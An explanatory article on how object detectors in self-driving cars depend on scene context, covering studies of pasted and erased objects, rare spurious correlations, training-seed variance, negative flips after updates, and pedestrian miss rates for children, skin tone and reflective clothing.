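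The table shows that objects became easier to find as they suited the scene better, but only up to the middle group, where objects and scenes occur together slightly less often than chance predicts. Beyond that group, detectors lost more candidates again. If context simply added evidence, objects should have kept getting easier to find.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of ways for objects to appear in familiar scenes. A cow pasted into a field may have the wrong size, lighting or position for that scene, which would make the detector less likely to recognize it. A neutral scene would avoid this mismatch because the detector hasn't learned how a cow usually appears there.

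The researchers also checked the pattern on unedited COCO photographs. They used a separate network to label each photograph's scene, then sorted 36,335 objects into five equal groups by how compatible they were with the scene. Compared with the middle group, misses were 29% to 66% higher in the least compatible group and 8% to 23% higher in the most compatible one. This is good evidence that cutting and pasting does not fully explain the pattern.

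It also makes the proposed explanation less convincing. A real cow in a real field has the right size and lighting, so something else must be lowering the scores of typical objects in typical scenes. One possibility is clutter, since cups in a kitchen often stand behind other cups. Another is that the five groups contain different objects, and one group may have more small or half-hidden ones. Such differences could also explain the penalty for unusual scenes, although the swap experiment, which uses the same object throughout, suggests that unusual scenes do lower scores.

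### How much of the effect comes from the editing?

A pasted object's edges and lighting are slightly wrong, and a detector might react to those flaws. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the swap with five levels of blending, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing. The curves kept their shape across all five levels, though the size of the effect varied.

Another of their checks raises more doubt about the headline numbers. They ranked the backgrounds by a deliberately meaningless score, based on the letters shared by the names of the object and the scene. As expected, detection no longer rose or fell along the scale, but misses were still 40% to 126% higher than on the original photographs. When they ranked backgrounds by raw co-occurrence instead, the change in misses ranged from a 15% fall to a 23% rise. The average effect of changing the background thus depends heavily on which backgrounds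 are included. The main figures weight each part of the NPMI scale by its length, so the sparsely filled extremes count for a lot.

The differences between backgrounds are more reliable than the averages. Every object in the candidate table went through the same editing, yet the loss was 3.6% in the middle group and 22.5% in the least compatible one. Editing alone would explain that gap only if it left worse traces in less compatible scenes. That could happen to some extent, because the blending corrected brightness by at most 15%, too little to make an object photographed in sunlight look natural in a cellar.

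Moving an object within its own photograph had a smaller effect. The researchers shifted objects by up to 40% of the image's size and filled the hole with matching texture. Misses rose by 16% on average, with almost no change for YOLO26 and a 41% rise for Faster R-CNN. Of these tests, this one comes closest to changing an object's placement, but the object may stay in the same kind of place, as when a person is shifted along a pavement.

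### Earlier tests that erased one object

Image networks use the background. *Noise or Signal*, a 2020 study, found that classifiers trained on pictures with the main object removed still named the object's class much more often than chance.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, erased a single object from a scene and left the rest unchanged, using a network to fill the gap with plausible background. They first tested a classifier that scores a photograph for each of COCO's 80 classes. In one example, the classifier gave a higher "keyboard" score to a picture with the keyboard erased (4.67) than to the same picture with the monitors erased (1.99), even though only the second version still contained a keyboard.

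The classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases under a strict test, which counts a failure if the picture without the object outscores even one picture that still contains it. Measured against the average score of the pictures with the object, the rate was 24%. For computer mice, the rate on the strict test was above 90%, even though the classifier's average precision for mice was 0.88. In one photograph with a small person and a kite, the classifier gave a higher "person" score after the researchers erased the person than after they erased the kite.

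They also tested a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, and scored it by how much its predicted region overlapped the true one, using the same measure as for a detector's boxes. For sidewalks, the overlap was 0.67 in 258 images with cars and 0.40 in 149 images without. For roads, it was 0.86 with cars and 0.68 without. Because these are different images, the gap doesn't show that the network needs a car to recognise a sidewalk. Streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, such as unusual paving.

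Erasing the car from an image and running the network again removes that problem. Doing so changed the overlap appreciably in 21% of cases for roads and 22% for sidewalks. These figures count both increases and decreases, so they measure how sensitive the network is to the car, not how often the car helps. Most other pairs of objects showed little effect, which Shetty and colleagues take as a sign that the missing car caused the changes, rather than traces of the editing. The network does depend on the car, but only in a minority of images, and the gap between 0.67 and 0.40 probably overstates this dependence.

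### Context in driving data

A detector trained only on streets may learn different associations from one trained on COCO, which includes kitchens, beaches and zoos. In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) studied four driving datasets, two of them computer-generated. They removed one kind of background at a time, such as road, while the detector was running, mainly by setting the network's internal values to zero wherever that background appeared. A detector trained on Cityscapes, a set of European street photographs, found 76% of the cars normally and 65% with the road removed.

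The loss was greater for small vehicles, as the Bayes calculation predicts, but there is another possible explanation. Each internal value in such a network mixes information from neighbouring pixels, so blanking out the road also removes some information about the edges of the cars, and edges make up most of a small car. The drop of 11 percentage points is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how much the road contributes as context.

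The background that mattered most differed between datasets. Road mattered most in Cityscapes and in images from the CARLA driving simulator, while vegetation mattered most in KITTI, which, like Cityscapes, contains real driving scenes. In Virtual KITTI, a synthetic copy of some KITTI scenes, car detection depended most on buildings, though removing them lowered it by only about 3 percentage points. Some of these figures are based on very little data. Removing vegetation in KITTI lowered the share of trains found by 44 points, but the set contains only 18 trains.

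If associations differ this much, a detector may do worse when it moves from one dataset to another. The Cityscapes detector's average precision for people was 40 out of 100 on new Cityscapes images and 29 on KITTI. Son and colleagues argue that differences in background contribute to such drops. They compared the network's internal representations of Cityscapes and CARLA images. In one deep layer, the backgrounds were about ten times as far apart as the cars when the comparison included a wide area around each car. When it included only a thin strip, the backgrounds were almost identical and closer together than the cars. Datasets also differ in their cameras, resolution and object sizes, so we can't tell from a drop alone how much of it is due to context.

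*Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates context bias with a detector that sees pedestrians mostly on sidewalks in training and may fail when they appear on the road. Its experiments compare whole datasets and don't test this example. Faster R-CNN was tested on CityPersons, a set of street scenes. It missed 29% of reasonably visible people after training on two collections of non-traffic images, and 22% when a street collection replaced one of the two. (Both figures are averages over a range of false-alarm rates.) Training on street images helped, but those images also had different crowds and camera angles, so this comparison, too, doesn't isolate the effect of surroundings.

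### The missing crosswalk experiment

A limited search found no published experiment that keeps the pedestrian and the street the same and changes only the crosswalk. *ContextShift* includes people among its classes, but Zlotnikov and colleagues report no separate result for them, and they change the whole background at once. The claim that pedestrian detectors rely on crosswalks is still a plausible inference from theory and from tests on other objects, and the figures above don't show how large the effect would be.

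The experiment would not be hard to build with the same editing tools. A researcher could erase the stripes under a pedestrian in one copy of a photograph, and an equally large patch of road markings elsewhere in another copy. If the detector misses more people after the first edit, the difference mostly reflects the crosswalk's effect, because both copies contain similar traces of editing. The researcher would have to report results for dim and distant pedestrians separately, since the crosswalk should matter most for them.

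The search found no equivalent test for stop signs either, such as one that erases the post and leaves the octagon. The nearest work varies the surroundings during training. *Effortless Deep Training for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) trained a detector on drawings of signs pasted at random positions on arbitrary photographs. A follow-up, *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (2020), compared several kinds of training background, including driving scenes, general photographs and random noise. A detector trained this way has no consistent post or roadside position to learn from. Measuring how much an ordinarily trained detector relies on those cues would require moving the signs in the test images instead.

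## How can a few training images change what a model associates?

In the invented crosswalk data, a dim figure away from a crosswalk got a probability of 0.21, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 discarded it. That number depends on how many of the 1,000 pedestrian images lack a crosswalk, which was 50. Suppose the developers replace 150 of the crosswalk pedestrians with people crossing midblock, so that 200 images now lack one. The 1,000 images without a pedestrian stay as they were, 950 of them with no crosswalk. The odds for the dim figure change as follows:

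Before: 5 × 0.05/0.95 = 5 to 19, a probability of 0.21

After: 5 × 0.20/0.95 = 20 to 19, a probability of 0.51

The detector now reports the figure. On a crosswalk, the same figure's odds fall from 95:1 to 80:1, and its probability still rounds to 0.99. But the 19 other dim shapes away from crosswalks also get a probability of 0.51 and become false alarms.

If x of the 1,000 are midblock pedestrians, the probability is x / (x + 190), which reaches the threshold at x = 190. Near that point, one more image raises the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but that can change whether the detector reports a person.

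The output in this example follows the proportions in the data, and about 7% of the images had to change to move it across the threshold. Real networks can learn an association from far fewer images if the feature rarely appears in other images.

### Three images in 60,000

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern to a few training images that all had the same label. In one run, for example, they added it only to a few images of the digit zero. The patterns included small marks in one corner and random noise over the whole picture. The training images came from three standard collections of small images: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), Fashion (60,000 items of clothing) and CIFAR10 (50,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

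After training, they added the pattern to test images and recorded how the network's output changed. Let f_c(x) be the probability that the network gives to the chosen label c for a test image x, and let x⁺ be the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

f_c(x⁺) − f_c(x) > ε

The threshold ε is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes. A score of 0.3 would then mean that the pattern raised the probability of "zero" by more than ten percentage points in 30% of the test images.

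Yang and colleagues trained five networks with different random seeds for each setting. With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three marked images than with none in all six combinations of dataset and label they tested. In some cases a single marked image was enough. The comparison with zero marked images is needed because heavy noise can push a network towards a label even if the noise was absent from its training images.

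Accuracy on unmarked test images gave little sign of the association. Across all the trained networks, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR10. The range was wider on Fashion, from 85.9% to 90.3%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the pattern to every test image from the other classes, and it fell further once training had included roughly 10 to 100 marked images. The association was therefore measurable before it caused many extra errors.

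The main result depends heavily on the pattern. Stronger patterns produced higher scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 across the three datasets. The simplest networks learned a small corner mark from fewer than 100 images, but the ResNets and VGG16, another standard image network, did not learn it. Noise over the whole image is far easier for a network to pick up, or more "available" in Hermann and colleagues' term, than a signpost or a distant stripe.

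### Ten photographs of one class

Natural features vary more than a fixed pattern does, so Yang and colleagues ran a second test on NICO++, a set of 55,838 photographs of sixty kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn, grass, water and dim light. They removed all the training photographs from one context except a few that showed the same kind of object. For example, the only autumn photographs left might be of aeroplanes. They then trained a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and counted how many autumn photographs of other objects it classified as aeroplanes.

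Ten photographs had a statistically significant effect in five of the nine trials, each a different pairing of object and context. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in nine trials on average. Some pairings needed more photographs, such as bicycles on grass, where the effect appeared at 20. By 100, every pairing with the dim or grass context showed it. A significant effect here means that the number of wrong answers reliably rose, but it doesn't indicate by how much.

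In this experiment, autumn was a rare context that appeared with only one object. Crosswalks are different, since every street dataset has thousands of empty ones. A closer match in driving would be something rare that always appears with the same label. If the only ten frames with road flares contain no pedestrians, a detector might learn to treat flares as evidence against a person, and then miss someone walking beside a crash. This example is an inference from the NICO++ result, which concerned whole-image labels.

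Such associations can form by accident. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a face classifier's training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background. Anyone who can insert images into a training set could also create an association deliberately, which security researchers call data poisoning. Developers who collect data from outside sources therefore have to consider both.

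### Why the change is sudden

To explain the jump from zero to a few images, Yang and colleagues analysed a linear model that predicts a label of +1 or −1. A genuine feature averages +m for one label and −m for the other, with variance s². A spurious feature has strength k in a small share g of all the examples, always with the label +1, and averages zero in the rest. It also has random noise with variance v. Solving this model with one feature of each kind shows how far adding the spurious feature moves the output when g is small:

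shift ≈ [ s² / (m² + s²) ] · [ gR / (1 + gR) ], where R = k²/v

R is the spurious feature's signal-to-noise ratio. The second bracket starts at 0, reaches 1/2 when g equals 1/R, and approaches 1 as g grows.

| Share of examples with the feature (g) | Second bracket if R = 100 | Second bracket if R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |

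With a noisy feature, the effect builds up gradually as more examples contain the feature. With a strong feature that barely varies elsewhere, half the effect is already present when one example in 10,000 has it. Any weight on a feature also multiplies that feature's noise in every example, so a large weight on a noisy feature makes predictions worse across the whole dataset to improve a few. If the feature is almost constant outside those few examples, a large weight does almost no harm. Penalising large weights discourages them even in this case, so it is one possible remedy.

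The first bracket describes the genuine feature. It is close to zero when that feature separates the labels cleanly and larger when the feature is noisy, so a spurious feature gains more influence where the object itself is hard to recognise. The Bayes calculation gave the same result for the dim figure. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the linear analysis applies to neural networks, but the analysis fits their finding that models learn strong patterns from fewer images.

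### The same data with a different seed

A model's associations can change even when its training data stays the same. Training starts from random parameters and usually takes the images in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on the JFT-300M collection, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values for the new parameters.

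They then tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation across the copies.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
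| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the ResNets' accuracy varies more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicts its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two ResNets disagree on 16% of ImageNet photographs, or 25% when only the classes shared with ObjectNet are counted, and on 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Their average accuracy on ObjectNet is about the same, but they often classify different pictures correctly.

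D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training set but have learned different rules. The 50 copies had different weaknesses, which suggests that the data alone does not determine which shortcuts a network learns. The researchers found similar differences in medical imaging. They compared two classifiers of retinal photographs that were identical except for the seed used in fine-tuning. The classifiers' confidence scores were similarly reliable on images from the four camera types in their training data, but differed markedly in reliability on a fifth type.

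*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) later found that even the small differences between runs on ordinary tests come mostly from which images happen to be in the test set. On ImageNet, the true error rate varied between runs by only about 0.03 percentage points. But the runs really did differ on shifted test data, which supports the distinction that D'Amour and colleagues drew.

Published figures on how much detectors vary between training runs mostly cover ordinary cases. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four COCO detectors three times each, and their average precision varied by 0.06 to 0.15 points out of 100. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), a detector trained five times on Cityscapes street scenes scored 51.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Neither figure separates out objects in unusual surroundings. Scores vary much more when a detector has little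 data to learn from. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a pretrained model to new detection tasks with a few examples each, and the standard deviation between seeds averaged 28% of the score. On one dataset, three seeds gave scores of 6.8, 11.6 and 15.0.

Two detectors trained on the same street data could likewise differ in how much they rely on a stop sign itself and how much on its usual surroundings. Even with the same average precision, they might then differ in how well they detect a school bus's stop arm. A developer who tested only ordinary signs would have no reason to prefer either detector. Nobody in these studies tested that case.

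### What an update can break

Collecting more data and retraining, the usual response to a failure, can make a detector worse at something it used to do, even if every old image stays in the set. For example, a midblock pedestrian might be somewhat clearer than the dim figure, with an appearance that favours "pedestrian" by 25 to 1. With the original 2,000 images, the odds are 25 × 0.05/0.95, or 1.3 to 1, a probability of 0.57. The developers then double the data with images from a district where every pedestrian is on a crosswalk, while the new images without pedestrians have the same mix as before. Now only 50 of 2,000 pedestrians lack a crosswalk. The odds fall to 25 × 0.025/0.95, or 0.66 to 1, a probability of 0.40, and the detector misses a person whom the previous version found.

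Researchers call this a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues measured this rate in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) for image classifiers that had to learn additional classes. In one comparison on ImageNet, the update lowered the error on the original classes from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the test images went from right to wrong. At these rates, in a test of 1,000 images, the new model would fix about 94 mistakes and make about 61 new ones, which would be more than a quarter of its errors.

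In another comparison, the update raised the error on the original classes from 25.6% to 28.4%, and the flip rate was 9.2%. Ricci and colleagues propose a training method that reduced the flip rate to about 6%. They attribute many flips to the added classes, which push the existing ones closer together, so that a slight shift in a boundary changes the answer. Some flips also affect images that the old model classified confidently, and Ricci and colleagues mention spurious correlations as one cause.

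Flips can also occur when no classes are added. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high flip rate when developers simply fine-tune a pretrained model again on the old and new data together. The ResNets trained with different seeds suggest why. Any two are about equally accurate but give different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs, so replacing one with the other could change up to 8% of the answers from right to wrong, and just as many from wrong to right, without any new data. Some of what looks like a side effect of new training images may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

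An average score can hide such losses because gains on other images offset them. If a company changes its software to fix one failure, as Waymo did for stopped school buses, it has to rerun the cases that already worked and compare the results one by one. In a car, it must also test the stages that follow perception, such as planning. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies driving systems whose planning model learned from the internal signals of an old perception network and may no longer work properly with a new one. It compares retraining the later models, fine-tuning them, and adding a small layer that translates the new signals into the old form.

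### Tracing an error to its training images

If a few images can create an association, a developer would like to find them. The direct way is to remove some images, train again and see whether the error disappears, which is far too expensive to repeat for every suspect. Data attribution methods estimate the result without retraining. The best-known tool is the influence function, which *Traceprop* (2026) gives as

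I(zᵢ, z_test) ≈ −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is a training example and z_test is the test example to be explained. Each ∇L is a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss on that example fastest. H describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. The result estimates how the test loss would change if zᵢ counted for slightly more in training. A positive value means that the training image made this error worse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that the estimate is a first-order approximation and that much of the recent work has gone into computing the H⁻¹ term efficiently for large networks.

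A developer may know which training image influenced a prediction but not whether the network used the person or the crosswalk in it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to regions within training images. They measure how similar the gradients of the training and test examples are, then calculate how that similarity would change with each pixel of the training image. In one test, a training photograph contained a person and a dog. The region with the person had the most influence on the prediction for a test image labelled "person", and the region with the dog had the most influence for one labelled "dog". The method also revealed shortcuts based on patches in the images.

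A small arithmetic example resembles the midblock problem. The correct answer is the sum of two numbers, but the second number is zero in all but one training example. That single example accounts for the entire prediction in a test case where only the second number matters. Similarly, if a training set had only one image of a stop sign on a bus, the network's answer for such signs could depend on that image.

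Near-identical video frames make influential training images harder to find. Removing one frame changes little if hundreds of near-copies remain, so a method that scores frames one at a time could rate all of them as unimportant. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) instead scores a group of examples by how much more uncertain the model would be without it. Random seeds also complicate the search, because the same data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts how an example changes the distribution of outcomes over many training runs. It reports examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average.

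The estimates need to be checked by retraining. Yang and colleagues gave an influence-based method the exact set of images that had the artificial pattern and used it to try to remove those images' effect from a trained network, but the spurious score hardly changed. Training the network for 70 more passes through the data without those images didn't help either. Deleting the images from the dataset is therefore not enough if the next version starts from the old parameters. Tests of attribution methods also use small datasets by driving standards. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, trained its image classifiers on 50,000 photographs.

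### From small classifiers to driving detectors

None of the experiments on rare associations used a driving detector, and Yang and colleagues say that their results may not extend beyond image classification. One reason for doubt is dataset size, since ten images are 0.02% of a set of 50,000 but only 0.0001% of a set of ten million. In the linear model, the spurious feature would need a signal-to-noise ratio 200 times higher to have the same effect in the larger set. A larger set is also more likely to include the feature with other labels, while the tests relied on it always appearing with the same label. Another reason is that detectors learn from bounding boxes as well as labels, and the boxes direct them towards the object.

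Other features of driving data suggest the opposite. A camera recording ten frames a second produces 200 images of a single 20-second encounter, all with the same background and lighting. One drive could therefore supply more than the "handful" of images in these experiments, with very little variation between them. Large fleets also keep encountering new rare situations, so some contexts will always have only a few examples, however big the dataset becomes.

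The evidence on seeds is closer to modern practice because BiT was pretrained on a very large collection of images before fine-tuning. Its copies differed less than the ResNets on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, and they disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images, compared with 6% of ImageNet images. More pretraining data raised accuracy on every test in the table, but the copies still differed in their predictions. Three images probably won't change how a driving detector recognizes an ordinary pedestrian, but its response to a stop sign on a bus or a person among road flares could still depend on a few recordings or on the seed.

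## Which pedestrians do detectors miss, and why do average scores hide it?

Take an invented test set of 100,000 pedestrians, 500 of whom (0.5%) are crossing midblock at night. A detector finds 40% of those 500 and 98% of everyone else. Its overall recall is

0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 98% = 97.7%

That is a respectable score for a detector that misses three out of five people in the dark middle of the block. The overall figure would hardly change if the detector handled them much better or much worse:

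| Recall for people crossing midblock at night | Number missed, out of 500 | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10 | 98.0% |
| 70% | 150 | 97.9% |
| 40% | 300 | 97.7% |
| 0% | 500 | 97.5% |

The total differs by only half a percentage point between a detector that finds nearly all of these people and one that finds none. Chance alone can produce a change of that size, since the average precision of the detector trained five times on Cityscapes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If an update made a detector miss the whole group, a developer who watches only the total could mistake the change for noise. Average precision can hide the same failure because it also averages over everyone in the test set.

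One way to find these failures is to score each group separately and look at the lowest result, which researchers call worst-group accuracy. In the example, the worst-group recall is 40%. This method only works if someone has thought of the group and labeled its members, and if the test set contains enough of them. A test set of 2,000 pedestrians would contain about ten people crossing midblock at night. If the detector found four of the ten, its true recall for the group could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. Splitting the group further, for instance into children and adults, would make the ranges even wider.

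### The rule of three

Suppose instead that a system has never failed in some rare situation. How many encounters must it get through before anyone can call failure unlikely? If it fails in a share p of encounters, and each encounter is independent of the others, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

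(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Bounding the failure rate below 1% takes about 300 encounters without a failure. If a car meets the situation once in 100,000 miles, that is 30 million miles of driving. A single failure raises the requirement to about 470 encounters, or 47 million miles.

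Real driving only roughly fits the assumptions. Three hundred passes of the same dark corner are not independent encounters. The system also has to stay the same throughout. Retraining can cause negative flips, where the new model fails on cases the old one got right, so a clean record may not carry over to the next version of the software.

### What the fleets' mileage can settle

In 2016 RAND, a US research institute, estimated that self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles to demonstrate their safety. The rule of three explains the size of that estimate. American drivers cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to rule out a rate that high. No test fleet had driven nearly that far at the time.

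Waymo has now driven that far. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, including 50 million since the end of March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives a rate of about two million miles a week, but 50 million in a quarter is nearly four million a week. At these rates, the fleet would cover the 30 million miles in the example in 8 to 15 weeks. But 300 encounters with a situation that arises once in 10 million miles would take 3 billion miles, or about 15 years at the faster rate.

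Driving more miles produces more encounters with pedestrians, but someone still has to check whether the car detected the person in each one. If a car fails to detect a person on the kerb and passes without touching them, there is no crash to report and the person does not appear in the car's object list. Company safety reports count crashes, which depend on the planner, the brakes and the pedestrian's reactions as well as on detection.

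Crash counts also average over all pedestrians. Waymo calculates that its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and Clubic puts the difference at 86 crashes. That works out to about 92 crashes for human drivers and six for Waymo. If the human baseline is right (Waymo builds it from police reports and adds 32% for unreported injury crashes), this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer such crashes overall. But six crashes are far too few to compare day with night, crosswalks with midblock crossings, or children with adults.

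A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US motor insurers' research body, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police than human drivers did over about 50 million miles, but that average hides large differences between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The institute cautioned that the Austin sample was small, so that last figure may be due to chance. Koopman complains in Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases. The dashboards do measure average safety, but it's hard to see how any count of crashes could measure safety for groups this small.

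### Children

Researchers can compare groups directly by testing detectors on labelled images. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. The study included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so these are the easier cases to detect.

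The researchers later revised the paper and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the current version the detectors miss 43.89% of children on average and 23.75% of adults. All eight do worse on children:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5% | 27% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 26% |
| YOLOX | 13% | 42% |
| RetinaNet | 14% | 44% |
| MGAN | 33% | 47% |
| ALFNet | 36% | 53% |
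| CSP | 38% | 50% |
| PRNet | 44% | 61% |

The adult column uses a random 80% of the adults, which barely changes the averages. The two best detectors miss children about five times as often as adults, while the worst misses them less than one and a half times as often. Here, the detector with the best overall score also finds the most children, but that score doesn't show how large the gap is. Children are 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label, so adding them to the adults raises the miss rate only from 23.75% to 24.3%.

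The four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians (the last four in the table) missed 29% of adults by day and 63% at night. For children, the miss rate rose from 49% to 80%. These figures come from the paper's first version, but the four detectors' overall results for children are identical in both versions. The night-time percentages are consistent with a group of just 71 children, so the 80% could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

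Rain probably raised miss rates for children and adults by about the same amount and left the age bias unchanged. The average gap is 21.6 percentage points in rain and 21.3 without it. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias, because three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer have a statistically significant age gap in wet weather. But every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect if the images contained only 20 children, and with so few, even a large gap can fail a significance test.

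Small size probably explains much of the age gap. The researchers found that children tend to have smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that people every detector missed tend to have smaller boxes than people every detector found. These findings don't show how much of the gap would remain between children and adults of the same height in pixels.

Having too few children in the training data could also contribute to the gap. To check for an effect of imbalance, Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap hardly changed. But the detectors were already trained, so this check doesn't show whether more children in the training data would have helped. Whether the surroundings contribute is also unknown, because the study didn't vary them.

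### Skin tone

The paper's first version made news for a different result. It reported that the eight detectors missed, on average, 38.58% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% of light-skinned ones, a gap of 7.5 points. *Seeing Darker-Skinned Pedestrians*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, repeats the largest differences for individual detectors, 30.71% for YOLOX and 28.03% for RetinaNet.

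The current version no longer supports the claim. The average gap is 0.44 points and is not statistically significant. YOLOX, which had shown the largest gap, now misses 4.19% of light-skinned people and 3.47% of dark-skinned people in images without rain.

The old results for the eight individual detectors already gave reason to doubt the average gap. Two detectors accounted for nearly all of it, and the other six had a mean gap of about a quarter of a percentage point. Those two also had exactly the same miss rate for dark-skinned people, 38.78%, although they are different models. The match could be a coincidence or the result of a processing mistake.

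A small difference between skin tones could still exist. Only one of the four datasets has skin-tone labels, covering 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people. With samples of this size, the gap for a single detector is uncertain by roughly two to four percentage points either way. Poor light doesn't seem to produce a gap in the current results either. In the lowest-contrast images, the detectors missed about 44% of dark-skinned people and 45% of light-skinned people, compared with 27% of each in the highest-contrast images.

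It is difficult to apply any of these rates to a robotaxi because the detectors in the study used only camera images, while most self-driving cars also use lidar and radar, which do not register skin colour. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, argued in *Seeing Darker-Skinned Pedestrians* that commercial systems usually build on open-source models and must therefore have similar problems. That is plausible for the age gap, since a child also returns fewer lidar points than an adult at the same distance, but companies don't publish the results that would confirm it.

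### Reflective clothing

Clothes that make a person easier for drivers to see can prevent a car's automatic braking from working. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports tests in which the IIHS drove three small 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h at night towards an adult mannequin crossing on a crosswalk from either side of the road. The researchers dressed the mannequin in four ways and left the crosswalk unlit or lit it to 10 lux or 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact with the headlights on low beam. A reduction of 100% means that the car stopped in time.

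| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None on the unlit road, some on the lit road | 30% unlit, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux | 100% |
| White | Some on the lit road | 34% | 100% |
| Black with a reflective jacket | None | 53% unlit, 58% at 10 lux, 62% at 20 lux | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | None | None | 100% in all trials but one |

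The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 trials, but no car's own rate was close to that average. The Honda hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%.

At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a mannequin in plain black clothes but did not slow at all when reflective strips were added to the same clothes. The strips follow a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person from the movement of wrists, knees and ankles.

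Kidd and Spivey say the cause is unclear, but suggest that the cars' software may have treated the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human form. The test rules out some other explanations, since the mannequin was the same size throughout and was on a crosswalk every time. Darkness alone can't explain the result either, because the Mazda did well in the same light without the strips. Only the developers could know whether they had too few examples of such clothing.

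The study measured braking, so it can't show whether a car's detector missed the mannequin or its planner didn't respond to the detection. It also covered only three car models, with at most three trials per condition, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Tests by the motoring organisation AAA support its findings, though. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. In the newer tests, the effect of high-visibility clothing, which roadside workers wear, ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

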